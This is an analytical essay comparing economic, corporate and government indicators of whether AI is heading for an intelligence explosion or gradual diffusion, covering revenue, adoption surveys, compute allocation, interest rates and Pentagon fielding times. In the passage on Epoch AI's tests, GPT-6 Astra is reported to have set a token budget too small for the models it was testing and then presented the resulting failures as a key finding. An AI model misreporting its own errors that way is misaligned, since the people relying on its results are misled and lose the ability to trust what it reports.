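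Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, whose revenue run rate roughly tripled in the year to August. Anthropic also looks larger by comparison because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, it records the full price while OpenAI records only its share.

Todd asked in spring 2026 whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it had most of the market, or slow towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold growth. Later results partly answer this question. The table combines quarterly figures from *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

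| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.5-fold | 36-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold |

Revenue was still twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but growth in the latest quarter was much closer to OpenAI's. The slowdown may reflect a shortage of chips rather than weaker demand. Todd had predicted that the growth of early 2026 couldn't last because there weren't enough chips to supply it, and Anthropic was rationing Fable 5 in June. Such a shortage would slow sales during either an intelligence explosion or gradual diffusion.

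You and Bye suggest two explanations for the boom. Coding agents may have become useful enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to set off a single burst of growth that will fade. Something similar happened after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI went from $28 million in revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, then slowed to threefold growth. Alternatively, each new level of capability may bring in a new group of customers, so that revenue keeps climbing as long as models improve.

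Sales broken down by model would help to distinguish growth driven by diffusion from growth driven by better models. If customers keep spending more on a model that hasn't changed for a year, diffusion is driving the growth. If spending levels off soon after each release and rises again only when a better model arrives, capability is driving it. The second pattern would count against the view that institutions determine how fast AI use grows, but it wouldn't show that AI was producing the better models.

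Revenue also understates growth in use, because prices are falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was dropping faster than prices had for any other transformative technology. If the price of a task halves while spending on it triples, customers are buying six times as much.

The generative AI market is still small compared with the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of world output. They calculate that revenue tripling every year would match today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Growth at that pace must either slow within a few years or transform the economy. Until then, it is consistent with both an intelligence explosion and gradual diffusion.

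### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI use show much less dramatic change than revenue does. The main recent sources are the US Census Bureau's business survey, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026); Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026); and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

| Source | What it counts | Latest reading |
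|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | About 25% overall, and over 60% in computing and publishing |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year, and 16% daily |
| McKinsey | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, no higher than before |

The share of employees who use AI can be more than half while the share of businesses is only a quarter, because the Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 100,000 staff. Employees may also use a chatbot that their employer never bought. Gallup's two figures are just as far apart because most people who use AI at work don't use it every day, and the 53% includes people who use a chatbot only three times a year.

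McKinsey's question comes closest to measuring whether AI has changed a business, but it counts a company that saved 0.1% of its costs the same as one that doubled its profit. The share could therefore stay at 37% while the gains inside those companies grew many times over.

AI seems to be spreading slowly to new firms while existing users rely on it far more heavily. The Census figure has risen only gradually, while the two leading developers' revenue grew 3.5-fold in about eight months. If the number of paying organisations rose by a third over those months, spending per organisation would have had to rise about 2.6-fold to account for the revenue. Stewart's report that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled is consistent with this.

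Most of that heavy use appears to be in software. You and Bye attribute the latest burst of revenue to coding agents, and businesses in computing and publishing are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average business. There are some signs of wider use in science. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But biologists use language models for much the same tasks as people elsewhere, such as literature reviews, writing and coding, and experiments on living cells still take as long as before.

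The gap between industries could help show whether slow institutions are holding back adoption. If the Census rate rose from 25% to 50% in two years while computing and publishing stayed near 60%, other industries would be catching up quickly, which is hard to reconcile with obstacles that take decades to clear. If the overall rate were still near 30% in 2028 despite much better models, the case that institutions slow adoption would be stronger. An intelligence explosion confined to the labs would remain possible in both cases.

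### Is the lag getting shorter?

Nobody publishes a direct measure of how long firms take to start using AI routinely for a task once it is good enough. The available cases suggest that this lag varies greatly. Coding agents became good enough in late 2025, and their revenue rose sharply within months. But doctors' use of chatbots for second opinions barely changed between the two years that the American Medical Association compared.

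Programmers can adopt AI tools unusually easily because they can try a new tool right away, test its output by running it, and undo its mistakes. A short adoption lag in software therefore shows that AI can spread fast where there are few obstacles, but it doesn't show how fast AI will spread in hospitals or power grids. Researchers would have to follow the same industry through several generations of models to find out whether the lag is shrinking.

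They would also have to know who did the installation. If AI is shortening the lag, AI companies should be able to serve many more customers without a matching rise in staff. Dina reports that Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, while its revenue grew twelvefold. But most of that spending was stock-based pay, and the total covered researchers as well as the people who help customers. The customers' own engineers may have done most of the installation. OpenAI sent engineers to John Deere in 2025, which suggests that at least some large organisations still needed people to install AI.

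A better measure would be how many hours a customer's staff and consultants spend getting an AI system into regular use. If a typical insurer needed 10,000 hours to introduce one generation of agents and 1,000 for the next, this obstacle to adoption would be disappearing. That would be much stronger evidence against the diffusion-driven path than another year of rapid sales.

### The productivity J-curve

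US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years, which seems low if AI is as important as electricity.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that a new general-purpose technology pays off only after firms have retrained staff, redesigned processes and built new products around it. Official statistics count the hours spent on this work but mostly miss what it produces, because firms use the results themselves rather than selling them. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they benefit from an asset that the statistics never recorded. Plotted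 over time, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it moves ten of them to rebuilding its operations around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even if the rebuilding is worthwhile. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and produce 115 units. Productivity has risen by 28% from its low point, but by only 15% from its starting level.

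Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting this kind of hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put US productivity in 2017 nearly 16% above its official level.

Even without a J-curve, productivity figures can stay weak while AI is fairly useful, if only a minority of workers use it. If the 16% of employees who use AI every day were each 10% more productive and nobody else gained anything, total output per hour would be 1.6% higher. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among the usual year-to-year changes in productivity growth.

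Optimists can also use the J-curve to excuse disappointing figures indefinitely, since any of them could be the bottom of the J. To be testable, the claim has to specify when and where productivity will rise. Industries that adopted AI first should improve first, so computing and publishing should show unusual gains well before construction does. If they don't after several years of heavy use, the hidden investment probably isn't raising productivity.

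The present figure is nearly useless for choosing between the paths. Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take decades, and *AI 2027* puts the large economic effects after the acceleration in the labs, so neither view required a productivity boom by 2026. A jump to 5% or 6% a year across many industries would be far more informative, because slow reorganisation could hardly produce it.

### Does the lag lie in the models?

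All these comparisons assume that AI can already do the work and that institutions have failed to use it. Epoch AI, a small research group that studies AI, has tested this assumption on its own staff's jobs. It has no licensing board or procurement office to slow it down, so little would prevent it from using AI that could do the work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round's 11 realistic tasks, which covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six leading models each received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI marked the results against the standards it applies to its own staff.

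*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the task requirements on average. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a graphic that was supposed to match Epoch AI's style, although it had plenty of examples.

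In November, Epoch AI tested newer models on real tasks from its work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its capability index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither they nor four other models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had scored 174 on the index, up from 166 for Fable 5.1 in October. At the pace of 17 points a year that followed April 2024, that gain would be almost half a year of progress, though the difference is approximate because Epoch AI revised the index's method between the two scores.

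Other tests with strict standards also find large gaps. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test launched. Better software around the models accounts for some of that rise. On AA-Briefcase, where a model must complete weeks of office work from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files, Fable 5 ranked first but met every requirement on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

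Much of what looks like slow adoption is therefore probably due to AI's limited ability. A manager who won't hand over a job that AI gets wrong is being sensible, and changing institutions wouldn't alter the result. This makes the lag weaker evidence that institutions are slow. It is also slight evidence against an explosion in the very near future, because the models did badly at designing informative experiments and interpreting them, which are central to AI research.

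The results of tests like these can also change quickly. Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the whole job. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it finishes the job correctly only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Employers could therefore ignore AI for years and then adopt it all at once, even if their own procedures hadn't changed.

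In one small case at Epoch AI, the lag between AI being able to do a task and being used for it was very short. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. To separate the two causes, researchers could repeat this comparison in hospitals, banks and ministries, first establishing which tasks AI can do to the employer's standard, then measuring how long the employer takes to hand them over. If employers took years to hand over tasks that AI could clearly do, that would be good evidence that institutions determine the speed of adoption.

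### How AI companies divide their computing power

An AI company can use its chips to serve customers or to do research, and how it divides them shows what it expects each use to be worth. In an intelligence explosion, research could become valuable enough for a company to turn paying customers away. Under gradual diffusion, the profit comes from serving customers, so a company would devote more of its chips to that use as adoption spread. The split should therefore distinguish the two paths better than revenue does.

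Total spending on computing is now fairly well known. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Dina reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing that quarter, up from 48% the quarter before. Price explains part of this increase, because Anthropic bought about half of the computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show a move towards research.

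These totals are consistent with almost any split. If computing is the only cost of serving customers, the split depends on how much of each dollar of sales is left after paying for it.

| Left from each dollar of sales | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 60 cents | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
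| 70 cents | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 80 cents | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |

Better estimates exist for earlier years. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research. Epoch AI also separates research computing from other computing at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its Anthropic data cover 2025, before most of the growth, and rest on projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss, which imply costs of nearly $10 billion for the year.

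A company can devote a high share of its computing to research without an intelligence explosion. Research took about 70% of OpenAI's computing in 2024, when AI did little of the research. Young companies with few customers spend most of their money on development. A falling share is equally hard to interpret while budgets are growing this fast. If a company spends $10 billion on computing and devotes half to research, then spends $40 billion a year later and devotes 30% to research, its spending on research computing still grows from $5 billion to $12 billion.

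The more telling sign would be a company using a rising share of its computing for research while giving up profitable sales. If computing costs 40 cents per dollar of sales, each dollar of computing brings in $2.50. A company that moves that computing to research must expect the research to be worth more than $2.50 in the long run. But without outside money, a company can give up only a limited amount of sales. According to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and told investors that it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations.

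In September, Anthropic proposed three measurements for tracking AI development, one of which is how it allocates its computing. It expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down together. The share of computing used for research could then fall while AI's ability to do research kept rising, so anyone using that share as an indicator would also need to know about the agreement.

### The price of renting chips

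Chip rental prices reflect demand from every AI company and its customers. Todd expects the price of computing to move towards the value of the work one more AI worker could do. In spring 2026, an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent, and he estimated that it could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, at about 20 cents an hour each. An AI that could fully replace an office worker paid $50 an hour would be worth far more, so rental prices could rise sharply if such a system arrived while chips were scarce.

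Rental prices for chips had been falling by about 30% a year as newer ones came out, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that computing was still scarce in the third quarter. A sustained rise in prices would be evidence that AI work had become more valuable, although shortages of memory or electricity can also raise prices when demand hasn't changed. Millions of ordinary customers could cause such a rise as easily as a few labs running automated researchers, so it would be evidence of an explosion only if research accounted for most of the extra demand. Checking that requires data on how computing is split between research and serving customers.

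### What interest rates would show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) that bond markets offer a more general test. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and some will want to borrow against their future income. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. Both expectations should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest economic model,

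**real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth**

Here ρ measures impatience, including any yearly risk of extinction, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%.

The next table uses the same model to show how large the effect might be for a bond that pays out after ten years, with all rates compounded continuously. In this example, investors see some chance that growth will jump to 30% a year five years from now, and otherwise expect 2% forever. The last column replaces the growth explosion with a chance of human extinction before the bond pays out.

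| Probability that investors assign | Ten-year real rate if the risk is explosive growth | Ten-year real rate if the risk is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

Interest rates rise slowly at first as investors see explosive growth as more likely, because a bond's price mostly reflects the futures in which an extra dollar would still be valuable. A rise of one percentage point would correspond to about a 13% chance of explosive growth, but rates would rise by the same amount if investors expected steady diffusion to raise growth from 2% to 3%. Small movements therefore can't distinguish the two paths, though a five-point rise would be hard to explain by gradual diffusion alone.

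Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the theory with data from many countries, where higher expected growth tended to go with higher long-term real interest rates. They concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. If so, either investors had good reason to doubt a fast path, or people who believed in one could profit by betting on higher rates.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Long-term yields should have risen if each release had made an explosion seem more likely. In the standard model, the fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes had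 become less likely. Changes in uncertainty about growth didn't appear to explain the fall.

The result is surprising because most people in AI saw these releases as signs of progress. One possible reason is that markets react only to how a model compares with what investors expected, so a strong model can still disappoint them. Other economic news also arrives in the weeks after a release, and two years contain few releases to average over. The study also predates the acceleration of 2026 and the autumn's mathematical proofs.

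One objection to the theory is that it treats the economy as one household that shares in all the growth. If the gains from AI went mainly to the owners of AI companies, workers who feared for their jobs would save more, which would push interest rates down even as an explosion approached. Government borrowing and central bank decisions also affect rates. So does borrowing by companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, because they compete with everyone else for savings. They would do so whether AI led to an explosion or spread gradually.

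The few investors who expect an explosion may also trade too little to move prices, because they have little to gain from betting on one. An investor who bets that interest rates will rise may lose money for years before others agree. The eventual profits would be of little use, because the explosion would have either made everyone rich or killed everyone.

Market prices also depend on what investors can find out. If a company kept its best model private during an intelligence explosion, bond prices would reflect the older models on sale. A sudden jump in long-term interest rates would deserve attention, but calm markets are weak evidence that no explosion is happening inside a lab.

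## How quickly do governments put new models into service?

Governments would have to respond to an intelligence explosion, possibly with older AI models. Before officials can rely on a new model, security staff have to approve it, lawyers agree terms with the company, and employees learn what it is good for. *Fielding time* is the time from a model's public release to its routine use by a government body.

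### The steps from release to effect

| Step | What has happened by then | Where outsiders might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The company offers the model to ordinary customers | Company announcements |
| Security authorisation | Officials accept that the system can hold government data | Lists of approved services |
| Contract | Both sides agree on price and permitted uses | Contract notices |
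| Availability | Staff can log in | Press releases |
| Routine use | Staff rely on the model for ordinary work | User counts and surveys |
| Changed procedure | The organisation plans, trains or decides differently | Manuals, directives and exercises |

The order of the steps can vary, since an agency may sign a contract before security testing ends. Most announcements mark when a model becomes available, so relying on them underestimates how long it takes to reach routine use.

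The military effect depends mainly on changed procedure, which comes later still. If a logistics officer can draft a transport plan in an hour instead of two days, but the plan still waits ten days for signatures, the unit gets its trucks after about ten days instead of twelve. The larger gain comes only when the command changes who has to sign. Ding's argument that lasting power comes from spreading a technology widely also depends on these later steps.

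### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange this, and said it would be a primary criterion for buying models. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law.

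The target covers the availability of new models. Hegseth wrote that an "AI-first" force would also have to redesign its procedures and tactics as if AI had existed from the start. He gave commanders 30 days to name someone responsible for the redesign and asked for quarterly progress reports, but he set no date for finishing it.

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that this was the department's third such strategy in about four years, so the target alone is weak evidence that fielding will speed up. Five months later, on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement. Its stated aim was "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what the agencies' own staff could use.

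### ChatGPT's route to the Pentagon

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join it. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official said in June that it would probably arrive in early July. ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

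Security testing took months. A former defence official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for each model while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The resulting version, ChatGPT Mil, can handle sensitive but unclassified information. Officials said they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat. xAI's Grok took longer. The department had signed an agreement for it around the time the portal opened, but it appeared on the same day as ChatGPT, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

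ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, went live 45 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and less than seven months after the February announcement. Fielding time should be counted from the public release of the model inside ChatGPT Mil, but the Department of War's launch announcement doesn't name that model. If it came out in July 2026, the department came close to its 30-day target for the model, even though the product took months longer.

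### The civilian route

Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, a government-wide security review for cloud services. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) said reforms had cut the time for an authorisation from an average of over a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP (2025) later said its final review took under 30 days.

ChatGPT Enterprise took much longer than either figure suggests. On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) opened a fast track for AI services from companies that could meet the requirements within two months, and ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reports that the fast track also spared OpenAI from having to find an agency sponsor. OpenAI planned to finish the lowest level of authorisation by early November, but on 31 December, in *AI in Action* (2025), GSA still expected the first three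 fast-track authorisations in January. OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the next level up, Moderate, on 27 April 2026, just over eight months after the fast track opened. Much of that time probably went into preparing evidence and answering questions, which a figure for the final review leaves out.

Each agency still had to decide whether to use the service. Those that chose to could use GPT-5.5, which had come out earlier that year, even though approving the supplier had been slow.

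The time a government needs to put a new model into service therefore depends on whether it has already approved the supplier. The Pentagon's 30-day target looks feasible only for approved suppliers, and only if reviewers accept updates without starting again. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), major changes to a system typically trigger a new security assessment.

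### When a dispute stops the clock

Claude was already in use on the military's classified systems when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. Hegseth's strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

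The department came close to meeting that deadline. On 10 September the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reported Michael's view that relying on a single model had been a mistake. In May the department had signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

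Anthropic won one of its two court cases in late August, but a divided appeals court upheld the exclusion in the other on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). While the exclusion lasts, faster security testing would not help the department adopt Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November, so the department could meet its 30-day target for every approved supplier and still lack one of the best models.

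### How many generations behind?

Fielding time matters more when models improve quickly. The staleness ratio allows for this:

**staleness ratio = fielding time ÷ time between model generations**

The ratio is how many generations a system is behind the newest public model on the day it enters routine use. The table includes the 203 days ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil as an example of a delay between the two extremes.

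| Fielding time | New generation every 4 months | New generation every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | 9 |
| 203 days | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 days | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If an agency takes 18 months to field a model and companies release a new generation every four months, staff start with a system that is four to five generations old. At 17 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that system is about 25 points behind the newest one, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With a 30-day fielding time, staff are less than one generation behind. If companies start releasing models twice as often, every agency's ratio of fielding time to release interval doubles without any agency becoming slower.

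An eighteen-month wait is realistic for some government AI projects. Brookings reports that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so an agency that needs new money for an AI project has to plan it more than four model generations ahead. If the agency wants to survey the public about the new service, approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take another six to nine months.

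The ratio describes only the first day, and a system keeps ageing until somebody replaces it. If an agency installs the newest model that has passed its checks every U months, and F is the fielding time and G the time between generations, then

**average staleness = (F + U ÷ 2) ÷ G**

An agency that takes one month to field a model and updates once a year is on average (1 + 6) ÷ 4, or 1.75, generations behind. Updating every four months reduces the average to 0.75. In his strategy, Hegseth accordingly asks for rapid updates as well as fast first deployment.

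Both formulas count from public release, but lab staff can use new models earlier. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got a comparable model. Adding 15 weeks to an 18-month fielding time puts officials more than five model generations behind the lab staff whose work they may need to oversee.

### How much do staff use the models?

GenAI.mil has the best-known usage figures. The table draws on the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

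| Date in 2026 | Reported use |
|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million different users since December |
| June | 1.5 million daily users |
| July | Almost 1.7 million users |
| 22 September | 1.7 million have used it, and about 500,000 use it nearly every day |
| 24 September | More than 2 million users in one week |

These figures are not all consistent. Daily use is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds between June and September, so the June figure probably counts everyone who had ever logged in. The two September figures also conflict, because a tool's weekly users can't outnumber the people who have ever used it. The 1.7 million figure matches July's and may have been out of date.

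The estimate of 500,000 near-daily users is the closest measure of routine use. That is about 17% of the department's 3 million personnel, and Gallup found that 16% of American employees use AI at work every day. By this measure, after less than ten months with the portal, defence staff use AI about as routinely as the rest of the workforce.

But staff can get access to a model quickly and still use it only for simple tasks. One US official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, connect it to other software or use it inside email. That is one person's impression, and it seems to conflict with the 100,000 agents that staff had reportedly created on the portal by April. Perhaps features differ between users, or many of those agents are simple assistants. Another official refuses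 to look at any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once. The rule may teach them a useful skill, but it also raises the user count whether or not AI improves the work.

More intensive use would also need more chips. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department didn't have enough computing capacity, according to Harper. The plan to give staff access to frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks had been only partly carried out by September.

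There is less evidence that procedures have changed. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that was streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps by July. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that rapid adoption is already changing who makes decisions and who controls information in war. It would help to know how long a unit takes to plan an operation before and after it adopts a model. Hegseth ordered his officials to track roughly this kind of cycle time for the strategy's main projects, but only for internal reports.

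Civilian agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but the Defense Department is exempt. Brookings counted 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, though clearer reporting rules explain part of the rise. Of the projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or hadn't started operating. Many entries lack a permanent identifier, so researchers can't reliably measure how long a project took to go from pilot to service. They could do so if every entry had a permanent identifier and a date for each stage.

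### What fielding time says about the two paths

Fielding time, the time a government takes to put a new model into service, reflects how its institutions work, so on its own it is weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is under way. A ministry could take two years to approve a model during either an explosion or gradual diffusion. Fielding time could also fall because of a paperwork reform like FedRAMP's, without any improvement in AI, so the likelihood ratio for a shorter fielding time is close to 1.

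The staleness ratio shows whether governments are keeping pace with AI progress. Suppose a government cuts its fielding time from 18 months to six while the time between model generations falls from four months to one. The ratio rises from 4.5 to 6, so the government falls further behind even though it fields models three times as fast. But, like a wider gap between internal and released models, this rise adds little independent evidence of an explosion.

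A change in procedure would be more informative. As with businesses, a delay that shrank with each generation of models would count against the view that institutions set the pace, while a delay that stayed at five years would support it. But the delay is measured from a model's release, so it would not cover the best models if companies stopped releasing them. A government could then have an excellent staleness ratio while knowing nothing about the most important systems.

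### Should governments adopt AI faster?

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argued that the US government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI and would probably fall further behind. Many of the causes are long-standing, including too few technical staff, slow procurement, outdated computer systems, and career incentives that punish failed experiments more than they reward successful ones. If AI progress accelerates, even a constant delay in months produces a growing gap in capability. Vaintrob feared that officials would then be unable to handle threats from AI or oversee the companies building it. A late rush to adopt AI could be worse, because agencies would be installing more powerful systems with less time to test them.

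Vaintrob acknowledged that the gap might not widen if adoption became a top national priority. Adoption has since become a top priority at the Pentagon, where the number of people using generative AI has risen from about 80,000 to at least 1.7 million. That is evidence against a growing gap in access to chatbots. But the experience of the official who works much faster at home suggests that a gap in useful capability remains, and the civilian inventories suggest that many agencies are still experimenting.

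Others worry more about what governments would do with the technology. One reply to *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for more attention to the risks of making government dependent on AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that checks on military, intelligence and police powers are already weak. If AI replaces the people who carry out orders, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful one. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the June memorandum for speeding up adoption while paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

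Vaintrob shares some of these concerns and recommends measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical experts and fixing old data systems. Harder cases arise when governments gain speed by dropping a check. Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Clearing a backlog of forms and skipping the NSA's tests would both shorten fielding time, but only skipping the tests would make a dangerous flaw more likely to get through. A figure for fielding time is therefore hard to judge without knowing which step became shorter.

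### Fielding time in an emergency

Records from ordinary years may overstate how long a government would take in a crisis, when officials could waive rules and sign contracts within days. Vaintrob suggested preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. A reader replying to *The AI Adoption Gap* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this would save much time, because anything prepared outside government would still need approvals, procurement and training.

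The removal of Claude is a rough test of how quickly a government can switch models. The order came from the top, it had a deadline, and other companies were eager to supply replacements. Moving about 90% of the classified work still took six months, although the work on Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, moved much sooner. Six months is fast for a government but could be slow in an intelligence explosion, because in the growth model with r = 1.5, software improves about sixtyfold between the twelfth and eighteenth months after full automation.

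A government might not need to equip everyone, though. Fifty advisers with the newest model could help a president through an emergency while 3 million other staff waited for theirs. How quickly new models reach the few offices that would handle an AI crisis may therefore matter more than the department-wide average. A rising user count on GenAI.mil is almost no evidence of how quickly those offices get them.

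## Which indicators can outsiders track?

Public evidence about AI companies is patchy. Anyone can test a released model, and customers can see prices and usage limits. Outside evaluators see what a company agrees to show them, but companies keep some measurements internal. Governments can demand records but have so far demanded few.

The last two columns of the table are rough judgements, and the final one assumes that the reading is accurate.

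| Indicator | Who can see it | Delay | How easily a company could distort it | How well it separates the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Anyone | Days or weeks after release | Fairly easily, by tuning models for the tests or holding the best ones back | Poorly |
| Discoveries in public contests and problem lists | Anyone | Weeks to months | Hard to fake, easy to keep secret | Poorly to moderately |
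| Data-centre power and chips | Anyone with satellite images and permits | Months | Hard | Poorly |
| Research hiring | Anyone, roughly | Months | Fairly easily | Poorly until very late |
| Prices and usage limits | Customers | None | Easily, since the company sets them | Poorly |
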